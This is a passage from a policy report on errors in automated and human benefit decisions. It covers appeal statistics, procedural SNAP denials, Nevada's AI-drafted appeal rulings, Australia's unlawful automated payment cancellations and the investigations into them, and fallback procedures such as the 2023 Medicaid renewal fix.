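The share of errors that appeals correct is the share of wrongly denied people who appeal times the share of those who win, here 3% × 80%. The agency can't calculate it from appeal records alone, because it doesn't know how many people it wrongly denied. To estimate that number, it needs to review a random sample of denials that includes people who never appealed. Appeal records are useful for finding where errors occur. If 40 of the 285 reversals concern the same deduction, the software or the staff are probably handling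 that deduction incorrectly.

### The UK's disability appeals

Britain publishes unusually full figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of a long-term disability. Officials in the Department for Work and Pensions decide claims, usually after a health professional's assessment, so these figures cover human decisions. A claimant who disagrees must first ask the department to look again (a "mandatory reconsideration") and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

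Over the five years to April 2026, 28% of reconsiderations changed the award, according to *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the department's official statistics. Of the people who completed a reconsideration of an initial decision made between 2021 and 2025, 34% then appealed. The department changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 19% of those appeals.

Most claimants who reach a tribunal hearing win. From April to June 2026, the tribunal decided for the claimant in 67% of Personal Independence Payment (PIP) hearings and 60% of hearings across all the benefits it covers (*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026)). But tribunal hearings have overturned only 3% of the initial PIP decisions made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025.

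Neither the 67% nor the 3% is the error rate. The 67% covers only people who persisted through two stages, and the 3% omits everyone who won earlier or gave up. The 3% will also rise a little, because some people who got a decision in 2025 are still waiting for a hearing.

Appeals that ended in the quarter to June had taken 37 weeks on average, and new claimants go without PIP while they wait. The tribunal received 46,000 appeals that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier, and closed 31,000. It had 129,000 open at the end of June, though the statisticians think that count may be about 5,000 too high. At the current pace, clearing them would take about a year even if nobody else appealed.

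### Denials that an appeal will rarely fix

Many households are denied benefits without a decision on their income. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* (September 2026) summarises a study of about ten years of records from one state. The state denied nearly two-thirds of new applications. It denied 35% of all applicants on procedural grounds, almost as many as it approved. At renewal it denied two in five households, more than 80% of them on procedural grounds.

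People with no earnings had the same high rates of procedural denial at renewal, although their incomes make it very likely that most still qualified. This is the study's best sign that the process was removing eligible people. The denial rate was 65% when SNAP's work requirements applied and 60% when the state had a waiver, and procedural denials accounted for the whole difference. The underlying paper, *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Cook, Cox and East, 2026), checked this result against people aged 50 and over, who were exempt. Medicaid's work requirement begins in most states in January, and these findings are a reason to expect more procedural denials there too.

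Los Angeles County approved 43.5% of SNAP applications in 2018 and 2019, denied 33.7% because of a missed interview, and found only 6.5% ineligible, according to NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*. Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, tested a remedy with 65,000 applicants there. Some could call for their interview when it suited them instead of waiting for a call at a time the county chose. Approvals rose by six percentage points, and early approvals doubled.

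Those extra approvals went to eligible people who would otherwise have been denied. Six points is a little under a fifth of the 33.7% who missed interviews. This probably underestimates how many of them qualified, since a more convenient phone call does not help everyone. The effect on long-term participation was smaller, just over two points, perhaps because many of the refused applicants would have applied again.

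An appeal does little for these households, because if the county scheduled an interview properly and the applicant missed it, the hearing official will generally find that the county followed the rules. Reapplying is quicker and does not appear in appeal statistics, but the household loses benefits for the weeks in between. In *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2025) linked SNAP records to credit reports and found that process-related denials increased debt and missed payments and lowered credit scores.

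Some of these denials are the agency's fault. In the 2023 reviews, 17% of states' requests for proof were inaccurate, as were 17% of their notices about missed interviews. Software that closes cases for missing paperwork will close them faster and repeat the same errors every time. Before sending such a denial, the agency could have the software confirm that the request went to the current address and that no unread document is waiting in the scanning queue. A rule engine can run these checks, and any case that fails one should go to a caseworker.

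### What gives an appeal a chance

In the invented example, the quickest way to correct more errors was to get more wrongly denied people to appeal, which they can do only if the denial letter lets them see the mistake. "You did not provide verification" is harder to dispute than "We did not receive your September pay stub from Target," which is easy to dispute with a receipt for the upload.

People who appeal also have to prove the error. In Arkansas, people who appealed a cut in home care could not have learned from a letter that the software ignored diabetes. They needed the decision record, including the version of the formula used to set their hours, and someone who could read it.

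Money affects who can wait for a hearing. Many SNAP households can keep their old benefits if they appeal quickly, but new applicants can't. Households that win may still have to wait for the money. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a state can take longer than ten days to increase benefits if it uses the household's normal payment date, as long as it pays within 60 days of the hearing request.

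Human review doesn't help if the reviewer can't change the result. Australia has been arguing about this since it gave an automated tool the final say on how much support older people get to live at home. Critics object that staff could not override the tool even when they thought its result was plainly wrong. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Patricia Sparrow, who runs the Council on the Ageing, said older people had been "carrying the risk" for nearly a year. Complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to open an investigation, and the government agreed to a change after a revolt in the Senate. According to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the change covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". Chaney, an independent member of parliament, wants new legislation, so this is one side's account.

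If that account is right, the test is too narrow. Suppose an experienced assessor thinks a woman with worsening Parkinson's needs 12 hours of help a week, but the tool funds only nine. Nine hours is not absurd, so it may not count as clearly incorrect, and the assessor's better-informed view would still lose. A reviewer who could only order the tool to run again would have even less power. Rerunning helps when someone entered a fact wrongly, but if the rule is at fault, a rule engine will return the same nine hours, and a language model might return a different answer only by luck.

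Disability organisations fear similar limits in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which is introducing automated tools to decide who qualifies and how much support they get. They are asking for a right to meaningful human review, which in practice depends on whether a tribunal can set the amount of support itself.

There is a serious argument for restricting overrides, because two people with the same needs should not get different support when one has a more generous assessor. Chaney accepts that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent. The answer is probably to let staff override with a written reason and to publish how often they do it, which would also show where the formula needs changing.

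### The Australian safeguards bill

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. It follows two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful scheme that used averaged income to claim debts from at least 450,000 people. The bill would set one standard for the whole federal government. Agencies would have to tell people when automation had determined an outcome, and officials would have the power to override high-risk decisions. People would also have the right to a fast review.

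The bill would also create a public register of automated systems under the Ombudsman. At least 23 agencies use automated decision-making and only four say so on their websites, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). Someone who doesn't know that software made the decision is unlikely to ask which version made it or what data was used, so the register might help people appeal as much as the right of review would.

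The government accepted both recommendations but is unlikely to support the bill. The department had already consulted during 2024 and early 2025, but a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said it was still consulting to make sure its own framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable". A private member's bill has little chance without government support, so for now Australian agencies have drafting guidance on automated decisions but no general law of this kind.

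### When AI drafts the appeal decision

Nevada has paid for a language model tool, built with Google, to help write rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. When someone challenges a decision, a state official called a referee holds a hearing. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the documents, looks up the relevant Nevada law and drafts a ruling for the referee to approve. Claimants would normally expect not to face a language model at this stage.

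Nevada turned to AI to reduce delays in unemployment appeals. Weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000 during the pandemic, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), and more than 10,000 appeals were still waiting in June 2024. People waiting for a ruling may have no income, so even a correct ruling can harm them if it comes late. This argument for using AI is weaker now, since The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the backlog had subsided.

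Nevada officials say their Google AI tool drafts a ruling on an unemployment case in five minutes. Checking the draft adds 10 to 30 minutes, so a ruling would take 15 to 35. Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* reports an average of three hours without AI, so the tool would save more than two hours on an average case. It saves no time on simple cases that take a referee only ten minutes. Skip Daly, a state senator, doubts the efficiency claim because of these cases, and he expects referees to become comfortable relying on the drafts.

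The contract required state workers to judge 90% of the tool's rulings correct, and the state wanted a somewhat higher rate. Reaching that accuracy took much longer than planned. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and missed some of the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, says the department has fixed these problems. At exactly 90% accuracy, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught only a fifth of them, roughly the rate at which the Los Angeles caseworkers chose the right answer after a wrong suggestion, 80 wrong rulings would go out.

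Referees should do a good deal better, because they ran the hearing, heard the witnesses and know things that the chatbot's users in Los Angeles did not. Whether they use that knowledge depends on how long they spend, and the time saved comes from spending less. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. Nevada could give the same 200 old appeals to two referees and measure how often they agree. The 90% would be respectable if the referees agreed 92% of the time, but not if they agreed 99% of the time.

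Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the model's draft says a claimant resigned when she testified that her manager sent her home for good, and the referee signs it, the mistake becomes a finding that a judge will be very reluctant to disturb. It would be safest for the referee to write the findings of fact before seeing any draft, and for the model only to find the legal provisions and set out the ruling, though this would reduce the saving. The state should also keep the model's draft with the final ruling so that a claimant's lawyer can see what the referee changed.

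The department does not need claimants' consent to use the tool. Dina Neal, a state senator whose bill on oversight of state AI failed in 2025, objects to this and plans another bill in 2027. In March the department expected to start using the tool within weeks. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, says the department has since done so and that claimants can't opt out. The state promised to check quarterly for invented facts and bias once the tool was live. The figures most worth publishing from these checks are how often referees change the result of a draft and how often courts then reverse the ruling.

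### Correcting everyone with the same error

A successful appeal corrects only one case. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 wrong denials in the earlier example came from a single outdated income limit. At the same rates, 120 of those households would appeal and 96 would win. The hearing official would have seen the same error 96 times, and the other 3,904 households would still be wrongly denied. With dated policy versions, the agency could find all 4,000 with a query and pay them the benefits they missed.

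Agencies need a rule that connects appeal reversals to software corrections, because hearing officials decide the case in front of them and may never speak to the people who maintain the software. An agency could require a search for similar cases whenever officials reverse, say, three decisions for the same reason in a month. A single reversal should be enough if the cause is a limit, a formula or a notice template, since every household in the same position will have the same problem.

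The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how hard it becomes to correct decisions for a whole group after years have passed. The tax authority used a risk model trained on past cases to help choose which parents to check. Officials then often demanded back the whole allowance over small mistakes or missing papers, and this strict repayment rule caused much of the harm. In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and later reviewed individual files to see whether anyone had lost more.

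Parents had to come forward, so the operation reached people who knew about it and trusted the authority enough to apply. The flat payment was faster than the file reviews, but it gave some families far more than they had lost and others, who had lost homes or jobs, far less. The reviews could be more exact, but they depended on old and often incomplete files and took years.

A benefits agency that catches its error within months can avoid most of this by calculating the missed benefits and paying them without requiring an application. Families would then have to report only losses that the agency's records can't contain, such as an eviction or the interest on a loan they took out to buy food.

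## Australia's job-seeker compliance system, 2022 to 2026

Australian government software kept cancelling unemployment payments under the old rule for more than two years after Parliament changed the law. The software is rule-based and uses no machine learning. An official investigator has since documented how the mismatch arose, why nobody noticed it, and how the department paused the cancellations and repaid people. The government restarted part of the system in October 2026.

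### How a missed appointment ends a payment

Australians on unemployment benefits have "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments and applying for a set number of jobs. Since July 2018 the government has enforced them through the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy and runs the software. Contractors, known as providers, advise job seekers and record missed obligations. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties.

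A job seeker who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia interviews them, and those it considers capable of meeting their obligations enter the "Penalty Zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third ends the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. JobSeeker, the main payment, was worth A$715 to A$837 a fortnight for most people in 2025, below a poverty line of A$978 for a single adult, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

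### Robodebt

Australians take faults in welfare software seriously because of Robodebt. Between 2015 and 2019 the scheme averaged the yearly income in people's tax records, much as MiDAS averaged quarterly earnings in Michigan, so many truthful claims looked false. The government conceded in court in 2019 that it could not lawfully raise debts this way. In July 2023 a royal commission concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm" Robodebt did.

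*System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*, an Australian Associated Press report by Garbutt-Young, traces the 2022 change in the cancellation rule to Robodebt. The official papers support this only weakly. The change took effect 15 months before the royal commission reported, and the government's explanatory memorandum gives flexibility as the reason. Robodebt had a clearer effect later, when DEWR cited it as a reason to delay a set of safeguards.

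### From "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act used to require a Services Australia official to reduce or cancel a person's payment if the person had persistently failed their obligations without a reasonable excuse. From 8 April 2022, the section said "may" instead of "must", so the official also had to decide whether a penalty was the right response in the person's circumstances. The memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

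Suppose a man in the Penalty Zone oversleeps and misses an obligation for the third time, arriving a few hours late without a reasonable excuse. Under the old wording of the law, his payment had to stop. Under the new wording, an official could decide that losing four weeks' income was too harsh for a short delay. In practice, the software cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded that he had no excuse. An official handled every case, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials had not considered whether cancellation was too harsh, although the law now required them to.

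Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, which affected 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, compared with about 16% of all people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

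### Two teams, each with half the answer

DEWR's policy staff thought the new wording would bring the law closer to existing practice, so they planned no change to the process. They assumed the department's lawyers knew that the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. Neither team checked with the other. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

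Services Australia came closest to catching the error. In April 2021, about a month before the bill reached Parliament, it asked DEWR what removing "must" would do and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill would support existing processes and that it understood there would be no effect on Services Australia. Services Australia raised no further concern. The Ombudsman found no record of how it had reached the view that there would be no effect. He thought haste had contributed, since this was one small part of a large bill.

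DEWR said it had also consulted the Attorney-General's Department and others, but gave him no evidence of this. They could hardly have helped unless DEWR had told them that a computer carried out the cancellations.

### Why the quality checks passed

Before each release, DEWR tested the software against its business rules, the department's own written description of how the system should behave. If a tester entered a third failure with no reasonable excuse, the expected result was a cancellation, and the software produced one. That test would have passed in both March and May 2022. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not confirm that the tests checked the software against the law at all. DEWR's other checks, such as reviews of demerits and training for decision-makers, mostly concerned the quality of people's decisions.

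Services Australia had a system for checking whether legislation supported a decision, and a team that investigated serious harm to customers. The Ombudsman doubted that either would have found the error, because the agency assumed the automation was lawful. The agency's agreement with DEWR required only case studies on request.

An agency that tests a language model can make the same mistake. If staff write the answer key from an outdated manual, a model that follows the manual will get full marks. Whoever writes the key should work from the statute and not see the business rules or the prompt. For the man who arrived late, the correct answer would be "an official must decide", and software that cancelled his payment would fail the test.

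### Ten months between discovery and pause

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The law changes and the software does not |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers, advising DEWR on something else, raise the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations without announcing it |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finish their advice |
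| 27 November 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman |
| 28 November 2024 | DEWR mentions the problem in a statistical release |
| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, describes it to a Senate committee |

DEWR took almost six weeks just to formally request advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk, but he thought it knew enough to act by March 2024. By continuing the cancellations, DEWR made job seekers bear the risk that the decisions were unlawful.

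A rough calculation supports him. The agencies made about 37 of these cancellations a month. If they were spread evenly, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning and about 130 after the draft advice. Pausing them would have cost about A$53,000 a month, because each cancellation withheld four weeks of payment, worth at least A$1,430. DEWR spent about A$1.26 billion on the employment programme in 2024–25. A pause might also have weakened the incentive to attend appointments, but people could still have lost a week or two of payment for their first two failures in the Penalty Zone.

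Departments are understandably reluctant to stop applying a law without firm legal advice, but DEWR had less reason to hesitate because the amended section no longer required anyone to cancel a payment.

### The safeguards that Parliament ordered

The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework but set no deadline. This legal instrument was meant to ensure fair treatment for people using the government's online employment services, covering natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility.

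DEWR drafted the framework and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023. After the royal commission reported, the secretary delayed the framework to align it with the Attorney-General's Department's work on automated decisions across government. DEWR also said that many of the protections already existed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered the delay unreasonable because the department could have made the framework and revised it later. More than a year had already passed between the legislation and the commission's report.

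He also thought the safeguards could have reduced the risk of the cancellation error, since the framework would have required reasonable steps to check the quality of automated processes. That is plausible but uncertain, because DEWR already had quality checks, and another one based on the same business rules would have missed the error too.

In mid-2026, DEWR's secretary, Duggan, promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to release a draft for public comment in August, more than four years after Parliament asked for one. The general standard that DEWR had been waiting for still does not exist, despite Kate Chaney's safeguards bill.

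### Deloitte's review

DEWR also hired Deloitte, whose US firm built Tennessee's Medicaid rule engine, to review the system. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) concludes that "assurance cannot be provided" about the integrity of the system's decisions. Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever included a way to exercise discretion, and it could not trace the business rules back to the legislation. Programmers had made many changes by writing exceptions directly into the code instead of using the rules engine, which left thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code.

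Separate faults in the software imposed wrong penalties on at least 1,326 people. DEWR's IT staff found one of them in April 2020, but the department did not fix it until August or September 2023. A repair then introduced another fault, which wrongly penalised 73 people. DEWR had to repay more than A$1.2 million for wrongly reduced payments, according to InnovationAus' *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe*. In two of the three incidents Deloitte examined, the code worked as its designers had intended in 2018, but they had misunderstood the policy.

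Deloitte nevertheless thought the error rate did not justify suspending the whole framework. It compared the 1,326 people with more than 640,000 cases a month over five years and got a rate below 0.01%. It quoted rates of 5% to 6.5% for manual data processing. The 0.01% figure is misleading because most of the monthly cases involved no penalty. It also omits the 985 cancellations that ignored the discretion, all of which were unlawful, so the error rate for that kind of decision was 100%.

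Deloitte acknowledged that its review could not check live data, saw only some of the older code and gave no legal opinions. The longer final report also contained mistakes. DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* include a query from an Australian Financial Review journalist about quotations that did not appear in the orders in *Amato*, the Robodebt court case. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and admitted that it had not followed its own review processes. The version posted that month removed more than a dozen errors, according to Region, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. The main finding about discretion does not depend on the faulty citations, because the Ombudsman reached it separately and DEWR accepted it.

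### A pause that did not stop the software

DEWR paused more powers as its reviews found more problems. The second row of the table covers people whose payments a provider has already suspended. They have to complete a set task, called a reconnection requirement, within four weeks to get their money back.

| Power | Paused | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a payment for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
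| Cancel a payment if the person does not reconnect within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancel or refuse a payment after someone leaves a job voluntarily or loses it through misconduct | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Reduce a payment for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Cancel a payment for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Still paused |
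| Suspend a payment for refusing suitable work | By the end of 2025 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |

The September 2024 pause followed a date error in the software, which counted the four weeks from the day it notified someone of the missed obligation instead of the day it notified them of the reconnection requirement. If those notifications were on 1 and 3 March, the person had until 31 March, but the software would cancel the payment on 29 March.

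After that pause, the system still cancelled 45 people's payments. DEWR told Deloitte that errors in its internal processes had caused this and that it had since added daily manual checks. Deloitte's first urgent recommendation was to stop the software from sending cancellations to Services Australia's computers when the secretary had paused them. DEWR was still blocking the cancellations by hand when the Ombudsman wrote his second report.

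In February 2025, seven months after the first pause, Services Australia was still sending job seekers letters saying they might lose their payment if they missed another obligation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this unreasonable because no such cancellation could happen. DEWR did not update its guidelines for providers until June 2025.

Around June 2026, Garbutt-Young reported that the system would be offline for several months for a major upgrade. Job seekers still had to meet their obligations. DEWR has referred only to paused powers in its statements, and in October it still had active suspensions to lift, so parts of the framework probably kept running.

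### Paying people back

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. It argued that the government's compensation scheme required it to establish each person's actual loss. Staff recommended compensation for 603 people based on existing records and asked the other 361 for more information. Only 54 replied, and 37 of them qualified. Staff then reviewed the records again and added 11 more. By 1 December 2025, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR had paid 604 people a total of A$872,964, an average of A$1,445 each, or about four weeks of the basic payment.

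DEWR recommended 651 people in all. By its own test, about two-thirds of those affected should have kept their payment, which suggests the missing judgement mattered a great deal.

The other third is harder to put right. An agency can recalculate a denial with the right income limit, but it cannot work out years later how an official would have judged someone's circumstances in 2022, because nobody made that judgement and there is no record of it. The result then depends on who has to prove what. DEWR asked job seekers for evidence of events up to three years old, and the Ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable.

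In its first letter, DEWR did not tell people when or why it had cancelled their payments. A later letter told successful claimants that they would receive compensation but not how much. Anyone who had also paid loan interest or late fees had to make a separate claim, and by 1 December 2025 nobody had done so. Some may have had no further losses, but the unclear process probably put others off. Paying the remaining 313 people four weeks of the basic rate would have cost about A$450,000. Some would have been compensated for money they had not lost, because they had found a job or moved to another payment, but DEWR could have checked its records for this.

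The Point (2026) reported that the December 2025 budget update added A$44 million, mostly for human decision-makers. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promised a simple application process for people affected by unlawful cancellations, with priority for those most likely to have lost money. By mid-2026 Duggan was still preparing to invite claims in stages. The number of people affected could be far larger than 964. The Ombudsman cited a Guardian report of an unofficial analysis that put illegal cancellations over missed reconnections above 300,000.

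### Decisions made before the last step

Adding discretion to the final decision does not correct the demerits and failures that lead up to it. Providers made those earlier decisions, and all 964 people had a provider. Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Common reasons were illness and confusion about the date, time or place. Services Australia investigates these failures whether or not the person complains, so the 27% is closer to a true error rate than the success rate of appeals is.

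In the Penalty Zone, the software suspended the payment before that conversation took place. People elsewhere in the framework had five business days to respond before a suspension. The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone those five days. Services Australia did not accept the recommendation, saying the decision was DEWR's.

He also found that demerits could not be appealed to Services Australia, and that the agency's cancellation letter gave no reason except that the person had no reasonable excuse. Information about review rights was in small print at the end. From July to September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the job seekers it assessed could not meet their requirements. In most cases, it reached that finding because the job seeker gave it new information. People who are less able to explain their circumstances are therefore more likely to enter the Penalty Zone.

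Both agencies largely accepted the Ombudsman's criticism. DEWR accepted every recommendation in the first report (*Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025), and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. DEWR acknowledged that it had not properly translated the law into the software in 2018 or in 2022. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepts the second report's recommendations that concern the department. Services Australia objected that the draft overlooked job seekers' earlier chances to explain themselves, but the 27% figure suggests that those chances often did not work.

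### What DEWR changed before the restart

On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two of the paused powers. Providers can again suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work, and the government can cancel payments to people who do not reconnect within four weeks. Beforehand, DEWR removed every recorded mutual obligation failure and lifted every active suspension for people in its three employment programmes. Some people who had deliberately skipped appointments presumably benefited, but keeping the old records would have meant basing new penalties on doubtful ones. The records came from software that Deloitte could not vouch for and from providers whose decisions Services Australia often rejected.

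DEWR corrected how the software counts the four weeks and fixed the notices about reconnecting, which explain why someone has to reconnect, by when, and how to ask for a review. Providers now have to declare that they are satisfied a person refused work before they suspend a payment for it. Their staff must complete training before they can open the compliance functions. DEWR also set up a team to monitor the framework.

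Job seekers now have five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage before a suspension, and DEWR mentions no exception for the Penalty Zone. After a suspension, they have four weeks to reconnect. Cancellations therefore could not have started until around 30 November, so there is no evidence yet on whether the repaired process works.

The other four powers remain paused, including the one that prompted the investigation. Duggan expected them to return in early 2027, once people rather than software make the decisions that require discretion.

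### Repair it or end it

The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), the main body for community welfare groups, complained to the Ombudsman in December 2024 and has asked the government to commit to permanently removing the whole framework (ACOSS, 2025). Its main concern is payment suspensions, which it says affect nearly 240,000 people every three months. In *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, ACOSS argues that the system should not continue when its reviewers cannot confirm that it is lawful.

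DEWR says that Parliament enacted these obligations and penalties and the department has to apply them lawfully. That is a fair reason for officials to repair the software, but it doesn't address ACOSS's objection that cutting off people who already live below the poverty line is wrong even when it is lawful. The Ombudsman noted that many job seekers are unlikely to find lasting work however hard they try. Only Parliament can settle ACOSS's objection. In May 2026 the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, announced broad changes to JobSeeker and complained that mutual obligations took up too much time.

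### Lessons for other agencies

Agencies should check their software after every amendment, even those staff consider minor. For each changed sentence, someone could record the old wording, the new wording and the software step that applies it, and a lawyer and a developer could both sign that the step matches the new wording. In this case, the record would have shown that the law said "may cancel" while the software cancelled as soon as an official recorded no excuse. DEWR and Services Australia have since agreed a protocol on who does what when legislation changes, but it will help only if the people who know the code take part.

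They should also decide in advance what triggers a pause. One possible rule is to stop an adverse action within five working days if someone raises doubts in writing about its legality, unless a senior official gives reasons for continuing. The pause should apply in the software and to related letters, and staff should check daily that no paused action or letter has gone out.

A language model could make this kind of error harder to notice, although staff can fix an outdated prompt within minutes of finding it. If asked to consider a person's circumstances, the model could write a convincing paragraph about them even though no official had weighed them. The Ombudsman's guidance advises agencies not to automate discretion without independent legal advice, because the courts have not settled whether a human must exercise it.

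One case does not show how common such mismatches are. DEWR learned of this one only because lawyers working on something else noticed it, and similar errors elsewhere may be undetected. The Ombudsman also depended on what the agencies could produce, and their records of the 2021 consultation were sparse. He could show that the consultation was poor, but not that better consultation would have caught the error.

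The case also does not show that human decision-makers will do better. Officials spoke to the job seekers throughout, and they could start cancelling by default even with a new field on the screen. If the remaining powers return in 2027, DEWR could publish how often officials decide not to cancel. DEWR's own review found that about two-thirds of the people in the earlier cases should have kept their payment, so a rate near zero would be a reason to pause again.

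## Keeping benefits running when a system is stopped

Australia could leave its cancellations paused for more than two years because job seekers kept their payments. Stopping software that approves people is harder, because new applicants get nothing until someone decides their cases another way. An agency therefore needs a fallback procedure, a prepared way to decide cases and pay benefits while an automated system is stopped.

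### Why systems stop

The cause of a stop largely determines how much warning the agency gets and what it has to replace.

| Cause | Example | Warning | What the agency has to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered error | Medicaid renewal software in 29 states, 2023 | None | Automatic renewals and terminations |
| Court order | Florida's Medicaid notices, 2026 | Two months | Letters |
| Supplier dismissed or barred | IBM in Indiana, 2009; Claude in federal agencies, 2026 | 60 days for IBM, a few hours in one federal department | Anything from a chatbot to a whole welfare operation |
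| Retired model | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, 2026 | Usually weeks | One component |
| Outage | A cloud service fails | None | Possibly everything, including access to case files |

The evidence is thin. The eligibility systems in the table ran on written rules, and the language models that federal agencies lost were used for office work. Good accounts of how a benefits office got through an outage are even rarer. These cases can show what agencies needed, but not how often a fallback procedure works.

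Florida's case suggests that a fallback can be easier to build than an agency claims. Florida Trib's *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026) reports that the state sent nearly a million corrected Medicaid notices within months of the January ruling, despite its complaints about cost. The state has not explained how it produced them so quickly. The underlying system, which Deloitte runs, still had no permanent repair in July.

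### The 2023 Medicaid renewal fault

During the pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep everyone enrolled in Medicaid. From April 2023, states could again remove people who no longer qualified. Before asking anyone for paperwork, a state must check whether data it already holds, such as wage records, are enough to renew that person's coverage. Many states' software ran this check on the household as a whole.

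Suppose a mother and son have an income of 180% of the poverty level. Nearly every state covers children at that income, but most do not cover their parents. The software could have renewed the son's coverage without any paperwork. Instead, it sent one form for both of them and ended both their coverage when nobody returned it. This was ordinary rule-based software, and some states thought it complied with the law. A language model working from the same misreading of the law would have made the same mistake.

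The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which supervises Medicaid, wrote to every state on 30 August 2023. In *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), it ordered states with the fault to do four things immediately:

1. Pause procedural terminations for the people affected.
2. Reinstate everyone who had wrongly lost cover, back to the date of termination, and tell them so.
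3. Fix the software.
4. Adopt a stopgap until the fix was ready, such as checking cases by hand before ending cover, suspending renewals, or extending people's cover for up to 12 months.

CMS also made states, rather than households, bear the uncertainty about who was affected. A state that could not quickly tell which members of a household were affected had to reinstate all of them. If it chose to suspend renewals but could not identify the affected households, it had to suspend renewals for everyone.

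CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced on 21 September that nearly 500,000 people in 30 states (29 states and the District of Columbia, according to CBS News) would get their cover back. *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a lower figure of roughly 420,000 people in 28 states. A 29th state had the fault but corrected it before anyone lost cover. CMS told GAO that all the people who lost cover had been reinstated by January 2024, and that it had required pauses in 15 of the states.

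States reinstated benefits much faster than they repaired their systems. In April 2024, some were still renewing household members by hand while they waited for new software. CMS had unusual leverage in 2023 because states that broke the renewal rules risked losing temporary extra federal money. States might not respond as quickly to a future order.

### Indiana's two stops

In 2006 Indiana hired IBM to automate much of its welfare administration, under a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion. Louisville Public Media (2017) reported that residents applied through call centres, the internet and fax machines, and complained of long waits and lost documents. The expected automation did not happen. According to JD Supra, cases went back to caseworkers, and the work was consistently slower than IBM had agreed.

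The state demanded a corrective plan in July 2009 and cancelled the contract in October. eWeek reported that IBM had 60 days to wind down its part and that the state had to review 22 subcontractors in that time. Governor Mitch Daniels chose a hybrid of the old and new processes. According to Midpage, a trial court later awarded IBM $40 million over the transfer of subcontractors. It therefore seems the state kept the service going partly by taking over IBM's subcontractor arrangements.

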